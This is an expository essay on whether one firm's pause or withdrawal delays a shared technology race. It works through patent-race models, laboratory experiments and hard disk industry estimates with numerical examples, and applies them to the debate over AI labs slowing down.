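# Whether one firm's restraint slows a shared technology race

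## The question and the simplest model of a race

In a technology race, several firms spend on research towards the same discovery, and being first is worth more than being later. Chip makers and drug companies routinely run such races. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which responded by moving its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 (Doraszelski, *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, 2003). Economists have modelled these contests since the late 1970s, usually calling them patent races.

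Suppose one competitor leaves the race or slows down while the others remain free to do as they like. Does the technology arrive later, and if so, by how much?

In 2026 this question became an active dispute about AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) give the usual reason, which is that a company that slows down alone risks ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has written that a pause by one firm "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Lawfare). In a common version of this view, rivals carry on, or hire the idle engineers and fill the gap, and the technology arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway. The opposing view is that research produces discoveries, so if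 a firm that did a third of the research stops, that third is lost, and anyone who expects no delay has to explain what would replace it.

Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because who wins the race and when somebody wins it are separate questions. Talk of ceding ground is mostly about who wins. A firm that holds back can lose the lead to a rival and still delay the discovery by a year.

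### What counts as restraint

The frontier is the most advanced version of the technology that any firm has at a given date. Restraint is any deliberate cut in a firm's effort to advance the frontier, and it can take rather different forms.

A firm that withdraws from a race leaves for good, while a pause has an end. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on AI races, cites a two-firm race by Fudenberg and Koh in which stopping is irreversible. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which the firm resumes training if nobody else follows. This pause could cover only the largest training runs, or small-scale research on capabilities as well.

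A slowdown is a partial cut, and its effect need not be proportional to its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model of three AI laboratories. When a laboratory in the model halves the share of computing power it puts into research, from 50 to 25 percent, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The time does not double to 36 months because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing, so it has more of them when it reaches the later stages.

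People who want to slow advanced AI can still disagree sharply about pausing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a plan for slowing advanced AI but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and rejects this view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

Then there is the firm that keeps researching and merely stops releasing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* refuses to count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. Outsiders could easily mistake it for restraint, though. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others, and begin to earn profits and create risk, only after a lag. A quiet year of product launches is therefore weak evidence that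 a laboratory has slowed down. (Holding back a release may still slow rivals who learn from it, which is a different mechanism.)

"Slowing the race" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the first discovery comes later, which is what a patent-race model measures, since the model ends with that discovery. It can also mean that the frontier moves more slowly through a series of discoveries. A short pause might delay the next discovery without changing the long-run pace.

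### Independent luck

In the simplest model, discovery is random, but a firm can raise its chances by spending more. Each firm takes its own approach and may succeed at any moment. A firm's hazard rate, h, is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If h is 0.2 per year, the firm succeeds with probability 0.2 × dt in any short interval of dt years. If it were the only firm, it would take five years on average to make the discovery.

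Put several such firms side by side. In a very short stretch of time the chance that two of them succeed at once is negligible, so the chance that somebody succeeds is the sum of the separate chances. The total hazard rate is therefore

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht), and the average waiting time that follows from it is 1/H.

If three firms each have a rate of 0.2 a year, their total rate is 0.6 a year and the expected wait is 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. Without one of the firms, the total rate falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 30 months. This ten-month difference is the direct effect, which is the change in pace if every other firm carries on as before.

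If the firms' luck is independent and the others carry on as before, the wait grows by half when one firm holds back. So the others carrying on does not by itself mean that restraint achieves nothing. That conclusion needs a further assumption, either that rivals speed up or that the firms' research was never independent.

The ten-month delay is an average, and actual discovery times vary widely. The chance of a discovery within two years is about 70 percent with three firms and about 55 percent with two. Just by luck, the discovery could easily come sooner with one firm gone than it would have if that firm had stayed, which is one reason single historical cases are weak evidence here.

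Smaller acts of restraint have smaller direct effects. If one of the three firms halves its rate, the total rate is 0.5 and the expected wait is 24 months. If it stops for one year and then returns at its old rate, the expected wait is about 23 months. The pause adds little to the wait because the rivals may make the discovery during it and because the firm comes back. The effect of a permanent exit also depends on the number of competitors. With n equal firms, the exit of one lengthens the expected wait by a fraction 1/(n − 1), which is half when there are three firms and a ninth when there are ten.

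Suppose each discovery starts a new race, with all firms level again. The frontier then advances one step every 20 months on average with three firms, and every 30 months with two. Going from three firms to two therefore makes the average wait 50% longer, which slows the frontier's pace by a third.

These results depend on the strong assumption that a firm's hazard rate depends only on its present effort. A firm that has worked for ten years is then no closer to the discovery than one that has just started with the same budget. Doraszelski treats this as a defect of the early models, and in his own model the hazard rate has a second part that comes from accumulated knowledge. If accumulated knowledge matters, a firm may come back from a pause weaker than it went in, because knowledge fades when staff leave. A firm that starts no new experiments may also still have old ones running, any of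 which could produce the discovery. Its hazard rate would then decline over time instead of dropping to zero when it announces the pause.

### The same path at different speeds

With luck removed from the model, the firms differ only in speed. Each knows every step needed to develop the technology and must complete them all. One firm needs 20 months, another 24, and the slowest 30.

In a race among three firms where the fastest needs 20 months and the next fastest needs 24, the fastest firm determines when the discovery comes. If either of the other two withdraws, the discovery still comes after 20 months, so the direct effect is zero. If the fastest withdraws, the discovery comes after 24 months, a delay equal to its four-month lead. Effort by the slower firms doesn't affect the date unless the threat of being overtaken makes the leader change its pace. If a second firm also needed 20 months,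 the withdrawal of either leader alone would not delay the discovery.

This is the strongest version of the case against restraint by one firm, and it requires no reaction from the rivals at all.

Most research presumably lies between these extremes, because firms partly duplicate each other's work. Belleflamme (2014) explains in *Patent races* that several firms trying different ideas are more likely to find one that works, but firms pursuing the same target with the same idea waste effort, because only one of them can collect the reward.

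An invented example shows how duplicated work changes the direct effect. Each of three firms would have a rate of 0.3 per year if it worked alone. Half of that, 0.15, comes from ideas that only that firm is trying. The other half comes from a standard line of work that all three run in step, reaching the same results at the same time. The standard line counts once, so the total rate is 3 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6, which gives a wait of 20 months, as before. If one firm leaves, its own ideas are lost, but the other two continue the standard line. The total falls to 0.45 and the wait rises to about 27 months. From the same starting total, the wait would have risen to 30 months with no duplication and stayed at 20 with complete duplication.

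A firm's exit removes only the research that nobody else is doing, so its budget is a poor guide to the loss. It is an open question which industries have a lot of such research. Belleflamme quotes economists who put computing among the fields with many fertile ideas that do not compete with one another. Analysts of AI often reason as though every developer were following the same research path. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Converting computing power into months only makes sense if both sides are following the same path. That assumption seems about right for progress that comes from scale, but new methods require somebody to have the idea, so independent luck is probably a better model for them.

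### When rivals react

The analysis so far has held the other firms' effort fixed, but they have no particular reason to keep it fixed. A firm's best response is the effort that serves it best, given what the others do. Suppose winning is worth 600 million dollars more to a firm than remaining in an undecided race. Raising its hazard rate by 0.1 a year adds 0.1/12 to its chance of winning in the coming month, which is worth 5 million dollars. The firm should therefore do the extra research if it costs 4 million a month, but not if it costs 6 million. Rivals affect this calculation by changing what staying in the race is worth.

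In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's effort is its best response to the others' efforts, so no firm can gain by changing its own effort alone. The models compare the equilibrium before a firm leaves the race with the equilibrium afterwards.

Efforts are strategic complements when more effort by rivals makes a firm want to do more. Suppose each firm's best response is a rate of 0.1 plus a quarter of its rivals' combined rate. Three firms then settle at 0.2 each, because 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one withdraws, the combined rival rate facing each remaining firm falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so each slows to 0.15. Each then responds to the other's lower rate by slowing again, to about 0.138, and the rates eventually converge to about 0.133.

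Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort by rivals makes a firm want to do less. If each firm's best response is 0.3 minus a quarter of its rivals' combined rate, three firms again settle at 0.2 each. This time, when one firm exits, the remaining two raise their rates to 0.24 each.

Both cases can be compared by their pass-through, which is the fall in the total hazard rate divided by the withdrawing firm's former hazard rate. Each row below starts with three independent firms, each with a hazard rate of 0.2, and an expected wait of 20 months, then removes one firm.

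| What the two remaining firms do | Rate of each | Total rate | Expected wait | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 30 months | 1 |
| Ease off (complements) | 0.133 | 0.267 | 45 months | 1.67 |
| Speed up somewhat (substitutes) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 25 months | 0.6 |
| Make up the whole loss | 0.30 | 0.60 | 20 months | 0 |
| Speed up with the leaver's staff and chips | 0.32 | 0.64 | 19 months | −0.2 |

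A value above 1 means the other firms slow down too. A value between 0 and 1 means they partly make up the loss, and a negative value means the race gets faster because a firm has left it. With best responses this simple, the other firms' reactions alone can make the value negative only if each firm responds to a cut by its rivals with a larger increase of its own. The last row therefore assumes that the departing firm's resources go to its competitors.

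Duplicated work can be mistaken for a reaction by other firms. In the example with the standard line of work, the total hazard rate fell by only half of the leaver's rate, although no firm had reacted. To separate the two effects, a firm's hazard rate should count only what the firm adds to the total.

Rivals' reactions can matter even when one firm's restraint has no direct effect. In Gan's model, effort determines the arrival dates without luck, and all three laboratories start level. If one cut its research to almost nothing and the other two did not react, the first arrival would stay at 18 months. In the model, the other two each respond by reducing their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, which by Gan's formula delays the first arrival to about 20 months. The sum of the three research shares falls by 1.6 times the restrained laboratory's own cut. This ratio compares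 research shares rather than hazard rates, so it is related to pass-through but not the same measure. With a smaller prize, the rivals could respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

### Reading the old models in reverse

The models behind these ideas began with Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), followed by Lee and Wilde (1980). In 1983, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* made the hazard rate depend on how long a firm had been at work. Economists wanted to know how the number of firms in an industry affects its research, and whether firms in a race do more or less research than would be best for society. They were not considering a firm that stops on purpose.

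Their results still apply in reverse, because a model that predicts what happens when the number of firms goes from two to three also predicts what happens when it goes from three to two. This works better for a withdrawal than for a pause, since in a pause the remaining firms know that the absent one is coming back and will plan for it. An industry that has just lost its third firm also differs from one that only ever had two, because the third firm's engineers, machines and customers still exist and will go elsewhere.

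## How rivals respond when the winner takes everything

Loury's 1979 model and Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation make opposite predictions about how firms react when a competitor leaves. In both, the firm that makes the discovery collects a prize and the others get nothing. The models differ only in when firms pay for research. Loury assumes that each firm pays once, at the start, which implies that each remaining firm does more research after an exit. Lee and Wilde assume that firms keep paying until the race ends, and their model predicts that each remaining firm does less.

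When one firm holds back, the remaining firms make up part of the lost effort in Loury's model, but in Lee and Wilde's they cut their own effort too. Neither model supports the common view that rivals fully replace the lost effort.

The same numerical example applies to both. Three identical firms race for a prize V of 1 (say, $1 billion), and each firm's chance of success is independent of the others'. The discount rate r is 0.1, so a prize that arrives in a year is worth about a tenth less than one today. A hazard rate of h costs h²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost.

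### Paying once, at the start

A firm in Loury's model buys its hazard rate on the first day, for a price c(h), and keeps that rate until somebody makes the discovery. Call the combined rate of its rivals a. The firm's chance of winning at any given date follows from the hazard rates as before, and a prize won at time t is worth V × e^(−rt) today. Adding this up over all dates gives an expected prize of Vh/(r + a + h), so the firm's payoff is

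Vh/(r + a + h) − c(h).

(Loury's own prize is an endless yearly stream of profit, so his formula has V/r where this one has V.)

The firm should keep buying until a little more hazard rate costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. That is the first-order condition:

V(r + a)/(r + a + h)² = c′(h).

The left side is the marginal gain, and the right side is the marginal cost, which is h in the example. With three firms, a equals 2h, and solving gives each firm a rate of 0.463 a year. The total hazard rate is then 1.39 a year, so the expected wait is 8.6 months.

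If there are only two firms and each initially keeps its research at 0.463, the marginal gain from research rises to 0.535 while the marginal cost stays at 0.463, so both firms should buy more. More research helps a firm only if nobody else wins before it pays off, and the race tends to stay open longer with one fewer rival. A longer race doesn't raise the cost of the research, because the firm has already paid for it.

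Each firm's increase discourages the other slightly, and both settle at a hazard rate of 0.498 per year. The total is then about 1.00, and the expected wait is 12 months. The wait would have been 13 months if the two firms had kept their old rate. The pass-through is 0.85, so their reaction replaces only 15 percent of the departing firm's hazard rate.

Loury needs a stability condition to show in general that fewer firms mean a later discovery. The condition is that when one firm raises its research slightly, the others cut theirs by too little to outweigh the increase. The example meets this condition easily, since if one of the three firms raised its rate by 0.1, each of the others would want to cut its own by about 0.01.

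Rivals make up more of the loss when there are more of them. With ten firms instead of three, and the same costs, the pass-through of one exit falls to 0.58. Rivals also make up more when costs rise less steeply as a firm expands. If every extra unit of hazard rate costs the same as the last, the pass-through without discounting is 0.75 with three firms and 0.12 with ten. So one firm's restraint can be close to futile in a version of Loury's model, but only if the firm has many rivals and they can expand cheaply.

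### Paying for as long as the race lasts

Lee and Wilde kept the rest of the set-up and changed the bill. A firm now pays c(h) per year until somebody wins. Because it pays only while the race is open, its expected bill is c(h)/(r + a + h), and its payoff becomes

(Vh − c(h))/(r + a + h).

Write W for the value of this payoff, which is what a place in the undecided race is worth to the firm. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero and rearranging leaves a short first-order condition:

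c′(h) = V − W.

A firm that wins exchanges its place in the race, worth W, for a prize worth V, so it gains V − W. When a rival leaves, the firm is less likely to be beaten, so W rises. V stays the same, so the firm gains less by winning and has less reason to hurry.

In the example, each of three firms chooses a rate of 0.809, and a place in the race is worth 0.191. If one firm left and the other two kept the same rate, a place would be worth 0.280. Winning would then add 0.720, less than the 0.809 that the last bit of research costs, so both firms slow down. As each slows, the other is less likely to be beaten, which makes its place worth more. They settle at a rate of 0.696, where a place is worth 0.304.

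The total hazard rate falls from 2.43 to 1.39, and the expected wait rises from 4.9 months to 8.6. If rivals had not reacted, the wait would have risen to 7.4 months. The pass-through is 1.28, meaning the hazard rate falls 1.28 times as much as it would have without their reaction.

Efforts are therefore strategic complements in this model. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives a simple test for the two-firm case: efforts are complements whenever losing is worth less than staying in the undecided race. With a winner-takes-all prize, the losers get nothing and the test always comes out the same way. (It can come out the other way if losers receive something, which is a matter for the next section.)

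The extra slowdown shrinks as the field grows. With ten firms in the example, each already runs at 0.948, close to the maximum of 1 set by the size of the prize. One firm's exit therefore barely slows the others, and the pass-through is 1.06.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the reversal between the two models to whether a losing firm can stop spending. In Loury's model, a firm has already spent everything by the time it loses, so an additional rival reduces its expected reward but not its cost, and it invests less. If firms can stop paying when somebody wins, an additional rival reduces both the expected reward and the expected cost. Reinganum considers the second assumption more realistic because real firms can and would stop work once a rival held the patent.

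### When only one firm remains

The two models agree again about the last exit. A firm with no rivals slows down in both.

| Firms in the race | Rate of each, paid once | Total | Expected wait | Rate of each, paid as you go | Total | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.463 | 1.39 | 8.6 months | 0.809 | 2.43 | 4.9 months |
| Two | 0.498 | 1.00 | 12 months | 0.696 | 1.39 | 8.6 months |
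| One | 0.400 | 0.40 | 30 months | 0.358 | 0.36 | 33.5 months |

(Comparing the waits across the two models would be a mistake, since h²/2 is a single payment in one and a yearly payment in the other. What carries over is the change from row to row.)

Going from two firms to one, the pass-through is 1.20 if firms pay once and 1.49 if they pay as they go. In Loury's model, the remaining firm slows down, whereas the third firm's exit made the others speed up. This is because a firm's chosen rate in his model first rises and then falls as its rivals' combined rate grows. The firm in the example chooses 0.4 with no rivals, and its rate peaks at 0.5 before more rivalry discourages it. Loury shows that identical firms with at least one rival are always past this peak, but a lone firm isn't.

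Kamien and Schwartz had earlier found a similar pattern. As Reinganum reports, they studied a single firm that faces a given chance of being beaten. In some cases, a growing threat made the firm hurry at first and then take longer.

A lone firm will win eventually, so it hurries only because a later prize is worth less. If the firm is patient, having no rival can slow it drastically. With a discount rate of 1 percent instead of 10, two firms that pay as they go would each run at 0.67, and the expected wait would be nine months. A lone firm would run at 0.13, and the wait would be over seven years. In Loury's model, however, a sufficiently impatient firm speeds up even when it loses its last rival.

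Real monopolists may slow down even more. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes Kenneth Arrow's 1962 result that a firm with a market to itself gains less from a new technology than a newcomer would, because it loses the income it was earning from the old one. The race models leave this out because their firms can lose only what they spend on research.

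In an example from Doraszelski's paper, two firms pay for research as they go, the prize is 0.23 and the discount rate is 5 percent. When they race, each works at a rate of 0.167 and the discovery takes three years on average. If they chose their efforts together to maximise joint profit, each would work at 0.085 and the discovery would take nearly six years. If one firm instead withdrew without any agreement, by the same formulas the other would slow to about 0.11 and the discovery would take about nine years. One firm's exit therefore delays the discovery more than a cartel of both would, partly because one firm working fast costs more than two working slowly.

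That result depends on the race having only two firms. For a field with several close competitors, the three-firm row or the ten-firm example is a better guide.

### Which costs an AI developer can still avoid

An AI developer has both running costs, which it would stop paying if it lost the race, and costs it would still have to pay. Researchers' salaries are mostly running costs, since a firm can close a project and stop paying for it. So is computing power rented by the hour. A multi-year rental contract with a minimum payment is closer to a purchase for as long as it runs, even though the firm owns no chips.

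Data centres that a firm has already committed to don't quite fit Loury's model, because the cost in his model depends on how much research the firm chooses to do, and a finished data centre costs the same whatever the firm does next. Lee and Wilde's full payoff subtracts this kind of cost as a separate fixed amount, F. It can determine whether a firm enters the race, but it drops out of the first-order condition, so it doesn't affect effort. A developer with an enormous data centre and ordinary running costs therefore still reacts as their model predicts.

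Training a model can have a running cost even when the developer already owns the chips. If the same chips could serve paying customers, each hour of research means an hour of lost sales. The developer can stop losing those sales at any time by switching the chips over to customers, even if it paid for the building in advance.

Loury's assumption fits the next data centre better, because the firm still has to decide how large to make it and cannot return it afterwards. The fit is only partial, since a developer that loses the race can sell the computing power or use it for something else. The more of the cost it could recover, the less it resembles a losing firm in Loury's model.

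Loury compares races in which the firms knew the number of rivals before they paid. If a competitor withdraws unexpectedly halfway through, the others have already paid for their hazard rates and carry on as before until they can buy more, so the pass-through is 1 until then. Firms can change their running costs within weeks, but building a larger data centre takes far longer. This suggests that any easing off would come early and any speeding up from new construction would come later, though this is an inference from the two models and nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers.

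Constant costs seemed important in the ten-firm version of Loury's model, and AI developers may or may not face them. A developer can expand cheaply if it can buy as many chips as it likes at the going price, but not if it is waiting for electricity or trying to hire scarce researchers. Such shortages weaken the argument that rivals would fill the gap, at least until those rivals take over whatever the departing firm leaves behind.

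### Letting effort change over time

Firms in both models choose one level of research and keep it. In Reinganum's model, firms can adjust their research spending continuously, based on the date and on how much knowledge every firm has built up. This spending adds to a firm's knowledge, and the discovery can come at any moment. If no firm has succeeded by a fixed date T, they all give up.

With perfect patent protection, so that losers get nothing, she could solve the game exactly. If one unit of research adds one unit of hazard rate, each of n firms chooses at time t

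h(t) = 2(n − 1)Ve^(rt) / (2n − 1 − e^(−m)), where m = (n − 1)V(e^(rT) − e^(rt))/r.

She proves that with more rivals, each firm does more research at every date before the end. It follows that when one firm exits, the others slow down, as in Lee and Wilde. With the earlier values for the prize, the discount rate and the cost, and an end date five years away, each firm starts at a research rate of 0.80 if there are three firms and 0.67 if there are two. A year before the end the rates are 1.20 and 1.07, and at the end date both are 1.65. The pass-through falls from 1.33 at the start to exactly 1 at the end.

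Lee and Wilde's condition helps explain why the reaction fades. Firms ease off when a rival leaves because being in a race that no one has won yet becomes more valuable. Near the end date, being in the undecided race is worth almost nothing, however many rivals there are, so each firm works as hard as the prize alone justifies.

Research in the model also speeds up over time, but we can infer little about real races from this. Doraszelski traces it to the assumptions that the race has a fixed end date and that the prize keeps its full present value however late it comes, although the costs are discounted. When he removes the end date and discounts both the prize and the costs, the firms hold their effort constant, as in Lee and Wilde. The freedom to stop paying reverses Loury's result, and the freedom to adjust effort adds little.

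The firms in her model can respond to a rival's stock of knowledge, but in equilibrium they ignore it, because the chance of success in the next moment depends only on current research. The model is therefore a poor guide to a race in which one firm is visibly ahead.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from hard disks

Comparing industries with many firms to industries with few is a bad way to test these predictions because, as Gilbert points out, the number of firms affects innovation and innovation also affects how many firms survive. He adds that many studies don't account for differences that matter in the theory, such as whether an inventor gets exclusive rights. He finds that most models with exclusive rights predict stronger incentives to innovate in more competitive markets, but he sees only some support for the theory in the data.

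Laboratory experiments can test whether the number of competitors affects research, because the experimenter sets that number. In *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, Isaac and Reynolds (1988) had participants invest in research in a game where discovery was a matter of chance. They examined the effects of group size and appropriability, the share of an invention's gains that the inventor keeps. They claim strong support for the finding that larger groups did more research in total, and the Nash equilibrium predicted the central tendencies well.

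A smaller group did less research overall, which is evidence against full replacement. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model both predict that result, so it doesn't settle the dispute between them. Research per participant would distinguish the two, since it falls as the group grows in Loury's model and rises in Lee and Wilde's. Even when a model predicts typical behavior well, individuals can behave quite differently, and in a real race with three firms, one firm's behavior can matter a great deal.

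Isaac and Reynolds also report that research spending is inversely related to appropriability, the inventor's share of the reward. This is harder to reconcile with the models above. Reinganum's model suggests the opposite, because a larger reward for imitators makes every firm do less. Isaac and Reynolds derived their hypothesis from their own equilibrium model, so the direction of the effect presumably depends on the details of the game. This result is a reason not to treat the experiment as general support for winner-takes-all theory.

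Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the hard disk drive industry as it shrank from a dozen global firms to three in about 20 years. To work out how far regulators should let such an industry consolidate, they estimated how the number of competitors affects the incentive to innovate.

Igami and Uetake estimated a model of the industry because there were too few mergers, and too much else was changing, to simply compare innovation before and after each one. In their 2016 draft, they used sales and prices to estimate demand and then inferred each firm's production costs from its market share. In the model, at most one firm at a time gets the chance to invest in better productivity, propose a merger, leave the industry or do nothing. They chose the costs of these actions that best explained what the firms did from 1996 to 2015.

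The estimated incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, then levels off. Beyond three, strong firms still invest somewhat more as the number of rivals grows, but weak firms often invest less because they may soon have to quit. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Igami and Uetake say the effect tapers off at four or five firms.

Lee and Wilde's formula gives a similar curve. In the running example, each firm's rate is 0.36 with one firm, 0.70 with two, 0.81 with three and 0.86 with four, and it rises only slightly after that. In Loury's model, each firm does less as the field grows from two to three. On this point the hard disk estimates fit Lee and Wilde's model better, at least for small numbers of firms.

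The simulations in a later version show how much difference this makes over the life of the industry. Igami and Uetake (2019) compare rules under which regulators block mergers once the industry is down to a given number of firms:

| Regulators block mergers at | Average number of firms | Total innovations | Average technological frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm (in effect never) | 5.80 | 45.45 | 13.62 |
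| Two or fewer | 6.12 | 47.84 | 13.71 |
| Three or fewer (actual practice) | 6.24 | 48.79 | 13.73 |
| Six or fewer | 6.46 | 50.48 | 13.75 |

Allowing every merger reduces the industry's innovations by about 7 percent compared with actual practice. Total innovations divided by the average number of firms is about 7.8 in every row, so on average, losing a firm removes that firm's share of innovations and the others innovate about as much as before. That corresponds to a pass-through of roughly 1, about what one would expect on the flat part of the curve, where the industry was for most of its history.

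The frontier, however, is less than 1 percent lower when regulators allow every merger than under actual practice. Many of the lost innovations would apparently have helped a firm catch up with its competitors without advancing the best technology. For the date of a new discovery, the last column probably matters more than the total.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because the draft's data contain only about 25 investments and six mergers, so the curve depends heavily on the structure of the model. The draft also assumes that the industry's main technological trend, a doubling of recording density about every 12 months, continues whatever the firms do, so its estimates couldn't have shown whether having fewer competitors slowed that trend.

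A merger is also a poor stand-in for restraint. When one disk maker bought another, it acquired the other's engineers, and Igami and Uetake describe combining such teams as a main purpose of the deals. A firm that withdraws doesn't necessarily hand its whole team to one rival. The hard disk estimates are therefore better evidence of how the remaining firms' incentives change than of how much research is lost in total when a firm stops.

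## When losers share in the prize or the harm

In the race models so far, losers get nothing. A firm that loses a real race may copy the discovery or buy a licence to use it, and end up better off than if nobody had made it. Or the winner may take its customers, leaving it worse off. Let L be a losing firm's payoff, with V still the winner's payoff. The size of L largely determines whether the remaining firms slow down or speed up when one firm leaves.

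### Is a rival's success good news or bad news?

In Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay for research until the race ends, a firm with a hazard rate of h receives V if it wins. If its rivals, whose combined rate is a, get there first, it now receives L. Its place in the undecided race is worth

W = (Vh + La − c(h))/(r + a + h).

The first-order condition is still c′(h) = V − W, because L affects the firm's effort only by changing W.

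Suppose the rivals speed up slightly. The firm is now more likely to exchange its place in the race, worth W, for a loser's payoff, worth L. With h held fixed, W changes at the rate

dW/da = (L − W)/(r + a + h).

(The firm will also adjust h, but since h was already at its best level, a small adjustment makes almost no difference to W.)

If W is greater than L, faster rivals lower W, so winning adds more and the firm does more research. If W is less than L, faster rivals raise W and the firm does less. Because c′(h) = V − W, rivals' effort increases a firm's own effort exactly when its marginal cost of effort, c′(h), is below the prize gap, V − L.

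When a rival drops out of the race, a firm can relax if the rival's success would have hurt it. If the firm would have benefited from that success, it works harder, because it has lost someone who might have done the work for it.

According to the formula, a rival's success is good news for the firm only if L exceeds what the race would be worth to the firm with no rivals. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of rivals. If L exactly equaled it, a rival's success would give the firm the same value as working undisturbed, so the firm could ignore its rivals.

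In the running example, with V = 1, a discount rate of 10 percent and a yearly cost of h²/2, racing alone is worth 0.64 to a firm. The tipping point is therefore 64 percent of the winner's payoff. It falls to 38 percent at a discount rate of 50 percent and rises to 87 percent at a rate of 1 percent, because a patient firm doesn't mind waiting to win the whole prize itself.

### From three firms to two, again

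The following table repeats the earlier exit of one firm from a race of three, with different payoffs for the losers.

| Loser's payoff (L) | Rate of each of three firms | Rate of each of two firms | Expected wait before and after the exit | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.585 | 1.317 | 2.5 and 4.6 months | 1.34 |
| −0.5 | 1.194 | 1.000 | 3.4 and 6.0 months | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.696 | 4.9 and 8.6 months | 1.28 |
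| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.424 | 8.9 and 14.2 months | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.295 | 0.313 | 13.5 and 19.2 months | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.227 | 22.1 and 26.4 months | 0.49 |

If losers receive half as much as the winner, the remaining firms still slow down a little after one firm exits. If losers receive three quarters as much, the remaining firms speed up, but they replace only 12 percent of the lost research. Even if losers receive as much as the winner, the remaining firms replace only about half of it, so one firm's restraint still reduces total research in this example.

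A larger L also slows the race before anyone leaves. With three firms, raising L from 0 to 1 lengthens the wait from 4.9 months to 22.1, a much bigger change than any exit in the table causes. If one firm's restraint has little effect because the losers share in the prize, the race was probably already slow.

### When losing is worse than no race

When L is negative, a loser ends up worse off than if there had been no discovery. With L at −0.5, a place in the three-firm race is worth −0.19, so all three firms would be better off if the race had never started. Yet each does about 50% more research than it would if L were zero.

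One firm can't escape this loss by quitting. It stops paying for research but still loses 0.5 when one of the others succeeds. After the other two adjust their effort, the quitter's position is worth −0.48, while theirs has improved from −0.19 to 0. In this model, the usual complaint that stopping alone hurts the firm that stops and helps its rivals is correct.

In this model, the worse it is to lose to a competitor, the more the remaining firms slow down once one firm has stopped. People who argue that a firm must not stop, because losing would be disastrous, often add that its rivals would fill the gap anyway, but here the first claim counts against the second. The effect is limited, since with three firms and these costs the pass-through stays near 1.33 however bad losing becomes.

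All this assumes that the harm falls only on losers. If the technology might also hurt the winner, V falls as well, and the prize gap may be small even though every outcome is frightening.

### When one success is enough for everybody

If L equals V, a firm gets the full benefit whoever makes the discovery, so each would like to free-ride on the others' work. Three firms in the example each choose a rate of 0.181. If they could agree on a common rate, they would choose 0.415, and the expected wait would fall from 22 months to under 10.

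A firm loses almost nothing by leaving such a race. If one of the three withdraws and the others believe that it won't come back, its position is still worth 0.82, because it saves its research costs and the others do somewhat more research. The value of the others' positions falls from 0.82 to 0.77 as a result.

In this example, the total hazard rate still falls when a firm leaves, because extra research becomes increasingly expensive for the remaining firms. If one contributor can easily do the whole job, the rate can rise instead. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the basic problem as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice, but each would rather someone else made it.

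Suppose the benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.25. A player who volunteers always gets 0.75. A player who holds back gets 1 if anyone else volunteers and 0 otherwise. These options are equally good when the chance that nobody else volunteers is 0.25. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone volunteers with the same probability. With three players, each holds back with probability 0.5, because the chance that the other two both hold back is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that all three hold back is 0.125. With two players, each holds back with probability 0.25, and the chance that both do is only 0.0625.

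Removing a player thus raises the chance that somebody volunteers from 87.5 to about 94 percent, because the remaining players become more likely to volunteer, by more than enough to make up for the one who left.

Research races can have the same property. Let L and V both be 1, keep the discount rate at 10 percent, and suppose that each unit of hazard rate costs 0.2 a year, however much research a firm already does. A firm will then do a moderate amount of research only if its rivals' combined rate is exactly 0.4. With three firms, each has a rate of 0.2, for a total of 0.6 and an expected wait of 20 months. With two, each has a rate of 0.4, for a total of 0.8 and an expected wait of 15 months. The pass-through is −1, so when one of the three firms stops, the discovery comes sooner on average, even though nobody inherits that firm's staff or equipment.

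This equilibrium is unreliable. When its rivals' effort totals 0.4, a firm does equally well at any level of effort, so it has no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.3. If it expects their total to be slightly lower, it does best by working as hard as it can, and if it expects slightly more, it does best by doing nothing. Any small error would therefore push the firms away from the equilibrium.

The equilibrium also makes odd predictions when the players differ. If one of two volunteers faces a cost of 0.2 and the other a cost of 0.4, the first volunteers with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.8. The player with the higher cost volunteers more often because each player's probability must keep the *other* player indifferent.

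It seems more plausible that one firm does the work while the others wait, which is also an equilibrium if that firm can reach a rate of at least 0.4. Nothing then changes if a waiting firm leaves. If the working firm leaves, one of the others has to take over, and the delay depends on how long they take to settle which one.

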